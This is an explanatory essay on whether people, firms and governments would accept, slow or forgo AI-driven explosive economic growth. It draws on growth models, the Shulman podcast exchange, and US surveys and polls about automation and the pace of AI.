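# Would society choose AI-driven explosive economic growth?

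## What explosive growth is and where choice enters

Explosive economic growth means that gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, grows by more than 30% a year. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year, doubling in about 23 years. At 30% it would double in under three years, and after 25 years it would be about 700 times its present size instead of twice. Davidson (2021) used this threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, added the condition that output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick rebound after a disaster does not count.

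Nobody has observed growth of this kind. Probably the best modern comparison is China's catch-up, which brought sustained growth of around 10% a year and single years near 15%, but China was only one country and could borrow technology from richer ones. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and only a few hundred more to reach 3%, which suggests that another tenfold rise could come soon. Yet income per head in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years. On these data alone, Davidson would neither rule out explosive growth nor confidently expect it. The case for it rests on theory and on AI that can do nearly all human work, which does not yet fully exist.

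If that technology arrives, people could accept the growth it allows, or refuse, slow or delay it, as consumers, as voters and through their governments. Most people have no settled view on this.

### Labour that can be built

Growth economists call an input "accumulable" if an economy can get more of it by spending more. Machines and buildings are accumulable, but labour is not, since a country can't pay for a second workforce the way it can pay for a second factory. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary from the organisation where Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review, describes labour as probably the only key input today that isn't accumulable, and as part of the reason fast growth is unlikely without automation. Other bottlenecks may also limit growth.

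Full automation, in which machines can do, at a competitive cost, every task people are paid for, would remove the limit. The economy would then spend part of its output on chips and robots, which would serve as extra workers. They would produce more output, part of which would buy more chips and robots, and the cycle would repeat. For this to work, AI systems have to be cheap enough to copy, but none has to be cleverer than a person.

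Davidson argues that something like this loop ran through most of history. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output. The loop broke around 1880 because people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. If he is right, millions of private decisions about family size ended the last great acceleration without a public vote.

Ideas make the new loop stronger. One idea can be used in every factory at once, so an economy that doubles its workers and machines and also does more research can more than double its output. New ideas get harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu account for this using an existing estimate for the US economy. They find that growth still accelerates if doubling machines and AI workers, without any new ideas, would raise output by at least about 60%. Economists usually expect such a doubling to raise output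 by close to 100%, which leaves a wide margin unless another input, such as land or energy, soon runs short.

Restrepo (2025) reaches a less dramatic result from the same starting point. In his model, computers can do all valuable work, and output ends up proportional to the stock of computing power and labour. Output grows because computing power grows, and the speed of that growth depends on how much of their income people spend on building more computing power.

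### How much people would have to save

Erdil and Besiroglu work this out for a deliberately plain case in which technology stands still and the price of computing never falls. Output depends on workers (human or digital) and on other capital, with workers carrying a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3. Society saves a share *s* of its output and invests it, and each AI worker costs *c* dollars in computing and electricity. Growth is fastest if 70% of the investment goes to AI workers and the rest to other capital. With productivity set to match the US economy of 2019, and leaving wear and tear aside, the result is

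growth rate ≈ 1,262 × *s* ÷ *c*^0.7

and growth reaches 30% a year if

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000.

The estimated cost of an AI worker is about $15,000, the price of 2023 hardware that can perform 10^15 operations a second, which is a best guess of the human brain's computation. At this cost, the condition requires *s*^(10/7) to be at least 0.1, so the saving rate *s* must be at least 20%. This rate is ordinary for Western countries and low for East Asia.

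In this model, growth is proportional to the saving rate. At $15,000 a worker, a society that saves 20% grows at 30%, one that saves 10% grows at 15%, and one that saves 2% grows at 3%, about as fast as the world does now. So a society could slow growth by consuming the gains instead of investing them, without any law against AI. Saving could also rise or fall as AI spreads. Erdil and Besiroglu note that automation may shift wealth towards people who save a lot, while people who expect to be far richer soon may see little reason to save today.

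The 20% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If chips and other capital wear out at 30% a year (a life of a little over three years), a 20% saving rate only replaces what wears out, so growth is zero, and explosive growth requires saving 40%. Delays of a few years between paying for investment and being able to use it would cut growth from 30% to about 19%. Erdil and Besiroglu think this effect is small enough to ignore next to their other uncertainties, but it is not small for an economy just at the threshold. A higher estimate of the brain's computation, 10^16 operations a second, raises the cost to $150,000 a worker, and then society would have to save everything it produces. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out robot bodies, and at the time a single industrial welding robot cost on the order of $100,000.

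Falling hardware prices would greatly reduce the saving required. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of hardware costs about every two and a half years. Ten years at that pace would bring the $15,000 worker down to under $1,000, and a saving rate of 3% would then be enough, or about 6% with heavy wear and tear. How much a society saves could therefore matter a great deal when AI workers are new and expensive, but hardly at all a decade later.

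### Whose choice, and unsettled in what sense

The national saving rate is the combined result of what households, firms and governments each do for their own reasons, and nobody chooses it. It helps set the pace of growth even if nobody has thought about growth. The same is true of much else that affects growth, so it matters what one means by saying that society's preferences are undetermined.

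Some people have never formed a preference about explosive growth. If asked whether they would like an economy that doubles every three years, they would have to make up an answer, and might give a different one next week. Others have clear preferences that researchers and governments do not know but could learn from better surveys or a closer look at what people buy. Even if everyone's preferences were settled and public, society might still not have made a decision, because no vote, contract or treaty had combined them.

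Individual preferences don't always combine into a consistent social ranking. Suppose voters form three equal blocs. The first ranks fast growth above slow growth and slow growth above none. The second prefers slow growth, then none, then fast. The third prefers none, but would want any upheaval over quickly, so it ranks fast above slow. Majorities then prefer fast to slow, slow to none, and none to fast. If the voters compare two options at a time, the outcome depends on the order of the votes.

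Society also makes this choice at several levels. Individuals decide how much to save, how to vote, and whether to buy a service from a machine or a person, and some will pay extra for the person. Firms decide whether to use AI. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI systems prove too unreliable to trust unsupervised, firms will hold back out of self-interest, so a slowdown would not require any agreement. States can restrict the largest training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. They can also require human supervision of AI in courtrooms or hospitals, or interpret copyright law so strictly that developers run short of data. Groups of states can bind one another by treaty. Erdil and Besiroglu think lasting restraint would generally need such international coordination, which is one reason they consider regulation unlikely to block explosive growth.

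A decision at one level can undo a decision at another. Citizens who vote for limits on AI may still buy the cheapest service, even when it relies on AI, and if a state forbids a use of AI, the firms that want it may move abroad.

### Slower, later or never

"Holding back" growth can mean delaying it, slowing it, or forgoing the technology behind it. If an economy could grow at 30% a year from today and nobody interfered, its output would reach ten times the present level in just under nine years. If society delays, keeping growth at 3% for ten years before allowing 30%, reaching that level takes under eighteen years. If permanent rules slow growth to 10% a year, it takes 24 years. If society forgoes the technology and growth stays at 3% for good, it takes 78 years.

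A permanent slowdown that looks mild can therefore reduce output more than a complete but temporary stop. The stop delays every later milestone by the same number of years, here about nine, while the losses from slower growth keep compounding. People who want time to prepare and people who object to where the growth would lead may both call for a halt today, though their goals differ.

Rules that reserve some work for humans affect how much output rises in total as well as how fast. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the rise if machines do a practically unlimited amount of the automated tasks and people do the rest. If people keep a tenth of tasks and tasks depend moderately on one another, output rises a hundredfold. If people keep a quarter and tasks depend strongly on one another, it rises eightfold. Both estimates are somewhat high, since no machine can supply unlimited work. For growth to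 average more than 30% a year, the eightfold rise would have to happen in less than eight years, and the hundredfold rise in less than about seventeen and a half. A law that kept a quarter of all tasks for people could thus prevent explosive growth without stopping growth, as long as output also rose gradually.

Inertia might prevent explosive growth without anyone deciding to prevent it, because firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology. The economist Tom Cunningham tests this with a short calculation in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay of 2026. He assumes that potential output, meaning what the economy could produce if everyone fully used the available technology, doubles every year. Actual and potential output both start at 1, and at the end of each year actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to that year's potential. At that rate, half of any given gap would take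 20 years to close, which he considers a very conservative reading of the research on how technologies spread.

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.38 | 21% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.89 | 37% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.94 | 56% |
| 6 | 64 | 5.08 | 73% |
| 7 | 128 | 9.38 | 85% |

Growth looks normal in the first year and is explosive by the fourth. In the long run, actual output settles at about 7% of potential output, and both double every year. The 20-year lag leaves the economy only about four years behind where it would otherwise be.

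The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Cunningham gets the yearly doubling of potential by assuming that the number of AI workers doubles every year, starting at 100 million, about the number of top-end AI chips he expects in 2030. He assumes these workers can do everything a human can, including physical work, and accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually set a limit. He also takes the 3.5% from a world where the gap was small and applies it to one where the gap is enormous. By the fifth year, closing 3.5% of the gap means adding more than the entire original economy in twelve months.

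Cunningham does not discuss how slow adoption would also slow the growth of potential output. In his example, potential output doubles whether or not anyone uses it. But somebody has to pay for the new AI workers out of actual output, and a society that leaves nine-tenths of its potential unused has little reason to keep doubling it. The lag would therefore hold back actual output much more than the table suggests.

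The 3.5% could also change, because it reflects a great many decisions people make to buy, retrain, license or wait. To keep growth at 3% while potential doubles every year, they would have to cut the share of the gap they close from 3% in the first year to about 0.1% in the fifth, and roughly halve it every year after that. A rule strict enough to hold growth to 3% in the first year would therefore soon be too weak.

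### What economists forecast

Economists do not expect explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners, collected forecasts for the United States from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 people with a record of highly accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public. The median economist expects the economy to grow 2.5% a year around both 2030 and 2050, slightly above the recent rate.

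The researchers also asked for forecasts assuming "rapid" AI progress, with systems that surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Even under that assumption, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s is 3.5% a year, with a typical range from 1% to 7%. The AI experts forecast 5.3%. The economists' most common written reason was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its results, reports that some also noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

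Cunningham finds these numbers hard to understand, since AI in the rapid scenario can do almost everything and has another twenty years to improve. Part of the explanation may be that automating most tasks raises growth less than automating all of them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth cannot speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of "weak links", the slow steps that hold up everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper, apply the idea to US data. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they find that output is 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in their fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, still less than half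 the threshold. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he expects automation to come sooner.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who do assume AI that can do most or all tasks, call explosive growth this century "about as likely as not". Karger and colleagues find that most of the spread in their experts' long-run forecasts comes from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about whether such AI will arrive. This contradicts Cunningham's argument that the two camps disagree only about how capable AI will become.

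Some of that disagreement may be about human choices. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, and that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organisations could limit its use. A forecast of 3.5% therefore includes economists' guesses about how far society would adopt AI, and the published figures do not separate those guesses from their views of the technical obstacles.

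## The 2024 exchange on whether people would want it

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of advanced AI, thinks people would want explosive growth because they would want what it could provide. He made this case in 2024 in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do whatever a human mind can.) Shulman assumes that AI and robots can do any job a person can, using about as much energy as a human brain or body. He thinks an economy of such machines could double in size every few months.

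One listener thought this would be a calamity and replied with *Against Explosive Growth*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites that host much of the debate about AI. The listener and commenters disagreed about whether people who want the products of growth also want the growth itself.

### Incomes, cures and robot nannies

Government spending already reaches half of national output in some countries. Shulman argues that if output rose a hundredfold and governments kept redistributing the same share, people would be vastly richer even if nobody would pay for their work. He expects voters in a democracy to ask for more. He imagines someone who could earn $500,000 a year in wages but could receive $100 million a year if the state shared out the income from land and natural resources, and he doesn't think a vote on sharing it would be close.

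This gives people a reason to want growth only if they expect to be paid. Shulman himself worries about dictatorships, which would no longer need their citizens as soldiers, workers or taxpayers and could keep the gains for a small elite.

He also responds to the worry that people who expect to be rich soon won't bother to save. Many people won't give up spending today for a 2% annual return, but he thinks many would for 100%. After ten years of reinvesting everything, a saver would have 22% more than she started with at a 2% return, and 1,024 times her starting amount at 100%. A small minority that wanted growth could therefore supply most of the investment, whatever the majority felt about it.

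Shulman also thinks voters would support further growth if they knew that a little more of it could quickly cure diseases that were killing people.

Shulman's most detailed example is childcare. He recalls a prediction, which he thinks came from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, that nobody would ever want a robot nanny. He answers that a mature robot could provide what parents want from a nanny. It could be there day and night, draw on experience with millions of other children, and never become lazy or abusive when the parents left the room. It could tutor the child one to one and give expert medical care in an emergency. Parents could adjust how closely the child bonded with it, so that it didn't replace them.

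Most families could never buy human care on that scale, however rich they became. A week has 168 hours, so round-the-clock care takes more than four full-time nannies per child. If incomes are roughly equal, an hour of someone else's time costs parents about what they earn in an hour. Shulman doubts that many would spend their days and nights minding other people's children to pay for worse care for their own. He points out that billionaires could take turns waiting on one another's tables at great expense, but none do.

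The assumption of equal incomes matters because if a few people owned most of the machines, they could hire human nannies cheaply, as the rich do now. Human care still could not become common, because human hours would be limited.

*The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, disagrees with Shulman about robot nannies. It can't imagine parents leaving a child with something that looks like Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, and doubts that young children could form a healthy relationship with any robot, however competent. Shulman thinks people who rule out robot nannies are usually picturing today's machines. That seems a fair answer to the objection about looks, since later robots could look human. But it doesn't show that a child can safely attach to a machine, which Shulman assumes when he lets parents set the strength of the bond.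 *Against Explosive Growth*, written by a listener, adds that parents would have less reason to want outstanding tutoring in a world where AI did most of the thinking.

### Richer people and safety

People tend to buy more safety as they get richer. Wiblin suggested to Shulman that this could stop a boom halfway. After the economy had doubled a few times, people would have much more to lose, and the world would feel unstable. Better monitoring technology might also make it easier for countries to agree on a slowdown and check that others were complying.

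Shulman accepts much of this. He says that at top speed, an ordinary electoral term would be like having a single prime minister for the whole Industrial Revolution. New biological weapons might be developed before the defences against them. Even someone who strongly favours growth might be content for the economy to double every year instead of every month. He has "reasonable hope" that the world would not grow at the maximum speed.

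But he doubts that the wish for safety would "wildly" restrict growth, partly because voters would want the cures and partly because of military rivalry between states, which he considers the strongest pressure. He thinks a significant slowdown would be possible if the great powers could agree to contain that rivalry, but he gives no probability for it.

An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year. If it doubled only once a year, it would still grow by 100%, more than three times the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Society could therefore give up almost all the speed that Shulman thinks possible and still grow explosively. To keep growth below the threshold, people would have to insist on much more caution than he concedes.

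### What people would want after long thought

*Against Explosive Growth* describes itself as a "hot take", the core of which was written in about ten minutes. It defines explosive growth as an economy doubling in a year or in six months, which is growth of 100% or 300% a year. It argues that explosive growth would not happen this century if humanity paused for a "long reflection", a period of deliberation before anything drastic happens, and then built AI that acted on the conclusions. The claim is about reflective preferences, meaning what people would want after long and well-informed thought, and it rests on five premises.

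People dislike shocks. They enjoy gradual change and modest variety, such as the seasons, and an economy that doubled every six months would be nothing like that. This objection is only to the speed of growth, so it would not count against reaching the same level of wealth over several generations.

People also need to be needed, and they value dignity, belonging, recognition in their community, and the trust that grows out of helping one another. The author thinks they would keep some inconvenience in life so that they continued to depend on each other. Slower growth would not meet this objection, because machines that can do everything remove the practical reason for depending on other people, however gradually the machines arrive. Society would have to reserve some work for humans permanently, and the amount of growth it gave up would depend on how much work it reserved.

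The author expects people to prefer real, natural and traditional things to imitations. Few would choose to live full-time in virtual reality, even if they would forget having entered it, and society would put up barriers to it. This would close off one cheap way to satisfy endless demand, but people could still want better houses, medicine and travel.

If people value wilderness, they have a reason to oppose the economy Shulman imagines, which would capture 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. To capture 10%, even perfect solar panels would have to cover about a tenth of the planet's surface, an area about a third the size of its land. Shulman expects some of this industry to spread over the oceans and eventually into space. That would leave more land undeveloped, though the industry would still take up part of the ocean.

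Finally, the author thinks a large majority would see their wellbeing as tied to being *Homo sapiens* and would leave later generations to decide whether to redesign human beings.

Even if all five premises are true, they don't show that people would reject growth of 30%. Most of them rule out particular kinds of growth, and the one about shocks is a much weaker objection to an economy that doubles every two and a half years than to one that doubles every six months. The author has only low to medium confidence in the premises, but is more confident that people who had reflected would not value profit, power or instant gratification for their own sake. That may well be right, but people can want growth for the sake of something else, such as a cure for cancer.

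In a related objection, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Against Explosive Growth* argued that a very capable AI that shared human values could leave slow-moving communities undisturbed while giving people access to some technology from the distant future. The commenter did not think the problems of sudden change were a compelling reason to "preserve death". Delay has a serious drawback, because people who die during a long reflection never receive the cures that come after it. But the commenter's solution works only if the cures can arrive without the upheaval, which *Against Explosive Growth* doubts.

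The post's forecast is close to Shulman's. Its author thinks explosive growth is "fairly likely" if business continues as usual, because AI would serve profit, short-term wants and national security, and because markets give people no way to deliberate together. The author and Shulman disagree about whether people would, on reflection, want what they would buy and vote for in the moment.

### One person's raise and everybody's

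A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether someone earning $100,000 a year would try to slow down a rise in their real income to $300,000 within two years. That is growth of 73% a year, well above the threshold for explosive growth. The reader thought most people would be delighted, even though such a raise is far outside normal experience, unless they saw a grave risk attached to it. The reader concluded that if people collectively follow their individual interests, the incentives strongly favour explosive growth.

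The post's author replied that the focus on income was "myopic" and that the raise would come with a new social order. Work would probably end, and with it people's chance to earn a place in their community. Free substitutes would replace the favours that friends and relatives now do for each other.

The weak point in the reader's argument is the assumption that people collectively follow their individual interests. Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents can accept a change worth $50,000 a year to her. Each acceptance also slightly weakens the town's shared life, a loss that every resident would pay $100 a year to prevent. If everyone accepts, each resident gains $50,000 but loses $100,000, so all of them would be better off if nobody accepted. Yet each does better by accepting, whatever the others do, because refusing costs her $50,000 and saves her only $100.

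Now suppose each acceptance does only $10 of damage to each resident. If everyone accepts, each loses $10,000 and comes out $40,000 ahead. People behave the same way in both towns, so an observer who sees them all take the money can't tell whether they are glad that everyone did.

A raise for one person differs from a raise for everyone in other ways too. Someone whose income triples can outbid her neighbours for a house on the beach, but she loses that advantage if their incomes triple too, because there are no more beach houses than before. A person asked about such a raise probably also imagines keeping her job. In the world Shulman describes, most of her income would come from the state, and she might answer differently if she were told this.

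The reader's argument is much stronger as a prediction of what happens when nobody organises a collective choice. People would accept raises individually, and the economy would grow.

The author suggested that people do give up income to keep their social order, citing conservatives who stay in the Rust Belt, the declining industrial region of the American Midwest and Northeast, rather than move to richer coastal cities, but admitted to not having studied the matter. The example is weak because people have other reasons to stay. Shulman mentions that limits on building have pushed housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times construction costs, so a higher wage there may buy little. Staying home also differs from voting to hold back growth, because the voter gives up other people's income as well as her own.

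### A brake that needs no law

People could also slow growth through what they choose to buy. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that machines already make excellent coffee, yet many customers pay for a human to operate the machine. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the newsletter that if only humans could produce some goods, such as human connection, those goods would become relatively more expensive.

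Suppose people spend 60% of their money on services that they want from other people, and the amount of these services doesn't grow. They spend the other 40% on machine-made goods, whose quantity grows by 50% a year. Statisticians weight each kind of product by its share of spending, so

measured growth = 0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 50% = 20%.

This economy falls short of explosive growth even though its factory output grows much faster than the 30% threshold. The whole economy would grow at 30% only if people spent 60% of their money on the machine-made goods.

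What happens next depends on how much more of those goods people buy as they get cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people increase the amount of goods they buy relative to services when goods become 1% cheaper relative to services. People spend a smaller share of their money on goods if the elasticity is below 1, even though they buy more of them, whereas the share rises if it is above 1. The table continues the example, using the spending shares at the start of each year.

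| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 6 | Growth in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20% | 11% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 28% | 36% |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.7 a realistic figure for consumers. At that value, output gradually levels off at about 4.4 times its starting level.

They nevertheless think it very unlikely that a taste for human work would prevent explosive growth, mainly because they expect the taste to cover much less of the economy. They guess that people would insist on a human for only 5% to 10% of today's tasks. Their estimate of how far unlimited machine work could raise output is larger if the workers it replaces move into the human-only tasks. If *f* is the share of human-only tasks and *σ* is the elasticity, with *σ* below 1, output rises by a factor of

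*f*^(−1/(1 − *σ*)).

For a tenth of tasks and an elasticity of 0.7, this comes to about 2,200. Unlimited machine-made goods contribute a factor of about 215, and workers changing jobs contribute another factor of ten. Together, they are enough for about 29 years of growth at 30% a year. For a twentieth of tasks, the combined factor is about 22,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that AI systems might come to own property and spend money themselves, perhaps without preferring human baristas. Energy use, chip production and military strength could also grow explosively even if consumers' tastes held down measured output.

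Shulman makes a similar point. He says that in the extreme case where people cared only about time with the original *Mona Lisa*, AI could do nothing for them. But if something machines can't supply started at 1% of the economy and came to dominate it only because everything else had grown a thousandfold, people would be enormously richer by then.

A small taste could grow into a large one, however. The economist Philip Trammell shows how in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

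10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods she has and *L* the amount of human work. Machines can give her up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one, so she has no great fondness for human work. But each extra unit of machine-made goods adds less than the one before, and its price falls accordingly. If *L* stays at 1, human work takes about 9% of spending when *K* is 1. It takes 52% when *K* is 5, and 99% when *K* is 10.

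Trammell doubts that the real economy would follow this path, partly because entertainment takes time. A concert takes up an evening, and most people would pay to avoid a dull film even if the ticket were free. As machine-made entertainment improves, people give up more enjoyment by spending an evening on anything else, so they may turn down human performances at any price.

Another reason is that people keep inventing new things to want. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same reasoning to predict that people would one day spend nearly all their money on songs, since they would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts. Instead people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Trammell concludes that a preference for human work will probably slow the decline in workers' share of income but not reverse it. He grants that the preference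 might last in some fields, such as chess, where people spend more to watch humans than computers. Arts, entertainment and recreation together now make up 1.1% of the US economy.

Because Trammell asks who will receive the income, some of his arguments have little bearing on growth. He notes that people might spend their fortunes on natural beaches and historical artefacts instead of human services. Workers would then earn a smaller share, but growth would be no faster, because machines can't make more old artefacts. New inventions matter much more for growth, but people's tastes could still limit demand for them. Trammell thinks people might never have enough of some things, including changes to the brain that let it feel more wellbeing. People attached to being *Homo sapiens*, as *Against Explosive Growth* describes them, would not buy those changes.

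People may also take their gains as free time. Basil Halperin, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, told Understanding AI that people would probably work much less with advanced AI because everything would be so cheap. As long as output depends on human labour, this can cancel growth. If an hour of work produces 30% more and people cut their hours by 23%, output stays the same. With full automation, production would continue without them, so the extra time off would reduce output by almost nothing.

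### Five or six per cent

Michael Strain, an economist writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, takes a position between the two sides. In *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (Project Syndicate, 2026), he welcomes growth of 5% or 6% a year in productivity, meaning output per worker. US productivity grew by about 3% a year at the peak of the 1990s digital boom and by roughly 1.5% after the 2008 financial crisis. Living standards double in 24 years at 3% growth and would double in 12 to 14 years at 5% or 6%.

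Strain thinks society first has to decide on its goal. It might want the fastest possible rise in total output, a fast rise that doesn't push up poverty and long-term unemployment, or policies that make the worst outcome less bad. These goals can require different speeds, and people who agreed on every fact could still choose different ones.

They would also have to weigh people alive now against people born later. Strain thinks many in the Rust Belt would have preferred slower productivity growth over recent decades because it would have softened the loss of factory jobs. But everyone alive today benefits from electrification and mass production, which earlier generations did not stop. People who lose their jobs to such a change can vote against it, but those who would gain most may not be born yet.

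He is optimistic about 5% or 6% because modern states have safety nets and widespread education, which Britain lacked when factories first spread there in the late eighteenth century. He thinks the United States managed the information age relatively well, though he calls this view controversial. Growth then was about 3%, so even his preferred rate goes well beyond the evidence. His rate is also much slower than explosive growth. An economy growing at 6% takes 25 years to become about 4.3 times as large, while one growing at 30% takes less than six. Strain doesn't consider rates as high as 30%, and a raise of 73% a year is far above that. Nobody in the exchange asked people about 30% growth.

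Strain also argues that few people would go back to the 1970s, and that people decades from now will feel the same way about their own past. He is probably right, but this is weak evidence about what people should choose in advance, since people acquire their tastes from the society they grow up in. People who grew up in the slow, interdependent world of *Against Explosive Growth* might be just as unwilling to leave it.

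## What people say in surveys and what they do

Shulman and *Against Explosive Growth* both guessed at what people want. Surveys record what people say they want (stated preferences), while usage figures give some evidence of what they want as shown by their purchases and actions (revealed preferences). For AI in the United States, the two seem to conflict. Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is moving too fast, yet about half use chatbots.

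### Which jobs people would give to machines

A survey by two researchers at Harvard Business School comes closest to asking about full automation. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from a census-matched sample of 2,357 US adults. Each participant gave ten ratings on average, and each occupation received about 25. Participants rated each occupation twice, according to *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where Friis works. They first considered AI as it was, and then imagined AI that could do the job better than a person at lower cost.

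The public supported automating 30% of occupations with existing AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI. Another 12% remained off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17.

The childcare score is evidence against Shulman's view that people who rule out robot nannies are just picturing today's machines. Participants rejected the idea even when asked to imagine a machine that did the job better. But one sentence about a superior machine may not have been enough to change what they pictured.

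People who object to a machine because it performs badly have no reason to object once it works well. Until then, their resistance delays adoption but does little to slow growth, since a machine that does a job badly adds little to output. Only objections that don't depend on performance could permanently reserve work for humans. For example, people who think a machine should never counsel a couple or lead a congregation will still object when the machine is excellent.

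The survey percentages don't quite support the Harvard Business School AI Institute's conclusion that most resistance to automation depends on how capable people think AI is. With existing AI, the public withheld support for automating 70% of occupations. With better and cheaper AI, it supported automating another 28% of occupations, or two-fifths of that 70%. Moral repugnance accounts for a further 12%, which leaves 30% of occupations where the public neither supported automation nor found it repugnant enough to rule out. People may have worried about unemployment or doubted that the machine would be better.

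That undecided group matters a lot for growth. The table shows the largest rise in output that unlimited machine work could bring, calculated with Erdil and Besiroglu's formula and their elasticity of 0.7. The calculation treats each share of occupations as the same share of tasks, which is crude because some occupations employ far more people than others.

| Work that people keep for humans | Share | Largest rise in output | Years of growth at 30% |
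|---|---|---|---|
| Only jobs they find it repugnant to automate | 12% | about 1,200-fold | 27 |
| All jobs they would not automate even with better, cheaper AI | 42% | 18-fold | 11 |
| All jobs they would not automate with existing AI | 70% | 3.3-fold | 4.5 |

Moral objections alone would therefore allow decades of explosive growth. If people also kept humans in the jobs they are undecided about automating, it could last at most about eleven years.

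Participants also judged occupations one at a time. Someone might accept automating file clerks' work while everyone else still has a job, but object to automating 58% of occupations at once. Friis and Riley find that the occupations people want to protect tend to pay more and to employ a disproportionate share of White and female workers. A society that followed these answers would automate many lower-paid workers' jobs first.

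### What workers want for their own jobs

People may think differently about work they do themselves. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks done on computers. If an AI system could do a task completely, they asked, "how much do you want it to do it for you?" Workers answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs.

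For 46.1% of tasks, the average answer was above 3 ("moderately"), which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6% averaged 2 or less. In arts, design and media, workers had a positive attitude to automating just 17.1% of tasks. One worker there wanted help with tedious parts of the workflow but "no content creation".

The most common reason for answers of 3 or higher, given in 69% of cases, was that automation would free up time for high-value work. This reason holds only if the worker keeps the job and some high-value work is left to do. With full automation, machines could do that work too, and the reason would no longer apply. These answers are therefore better evidence that people want a good assistant than that they want to be replaced.

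In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often said they wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of all tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. If workers insisted on that involvement after machines could do the tasks alone, output would grow more slowly than the technology allowed.

When Shao and colleagues asked how workers imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% mentioned its lack of human qualities. This fits Friis and Riley's finding that doubts about performance are more common than objections on principle. But Shao and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and two online work platforms, whose users are probably more comfortable with software than most people.

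Trust may not be enough to make people want full automation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of everyday tasks and paid work, found that people wanted automation most in travel, where the average was still only 2.40 on a five-point scale. People who trusted an AI agent one point more wanted about 0.47 points more automation. Even if trust caused the whole difference, a two-point increase in trust would raise the travel average only to about 3.3. People trusted teams of humans and AI about as much as human workers, and more than AI alone.

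### The pace of AI in national polls

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the newest national poll on the pace of AI, by the Associated Press and the survey organisation NORC, from September 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports similar results from February. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development, as explained in its article *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. The exact Fox figures below come from RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

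| Poll | Date | What people judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | How fast AI is developing | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026 | How fast AI is advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News | January 2026 | How fast the use of AI is moving | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |

The highest recent figure is from YouGov (2026), whose May 9–11 poll found 71% saying "too fast". In a similar YouGov poll about three weeks later, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents all said AI was advancing too quickly.

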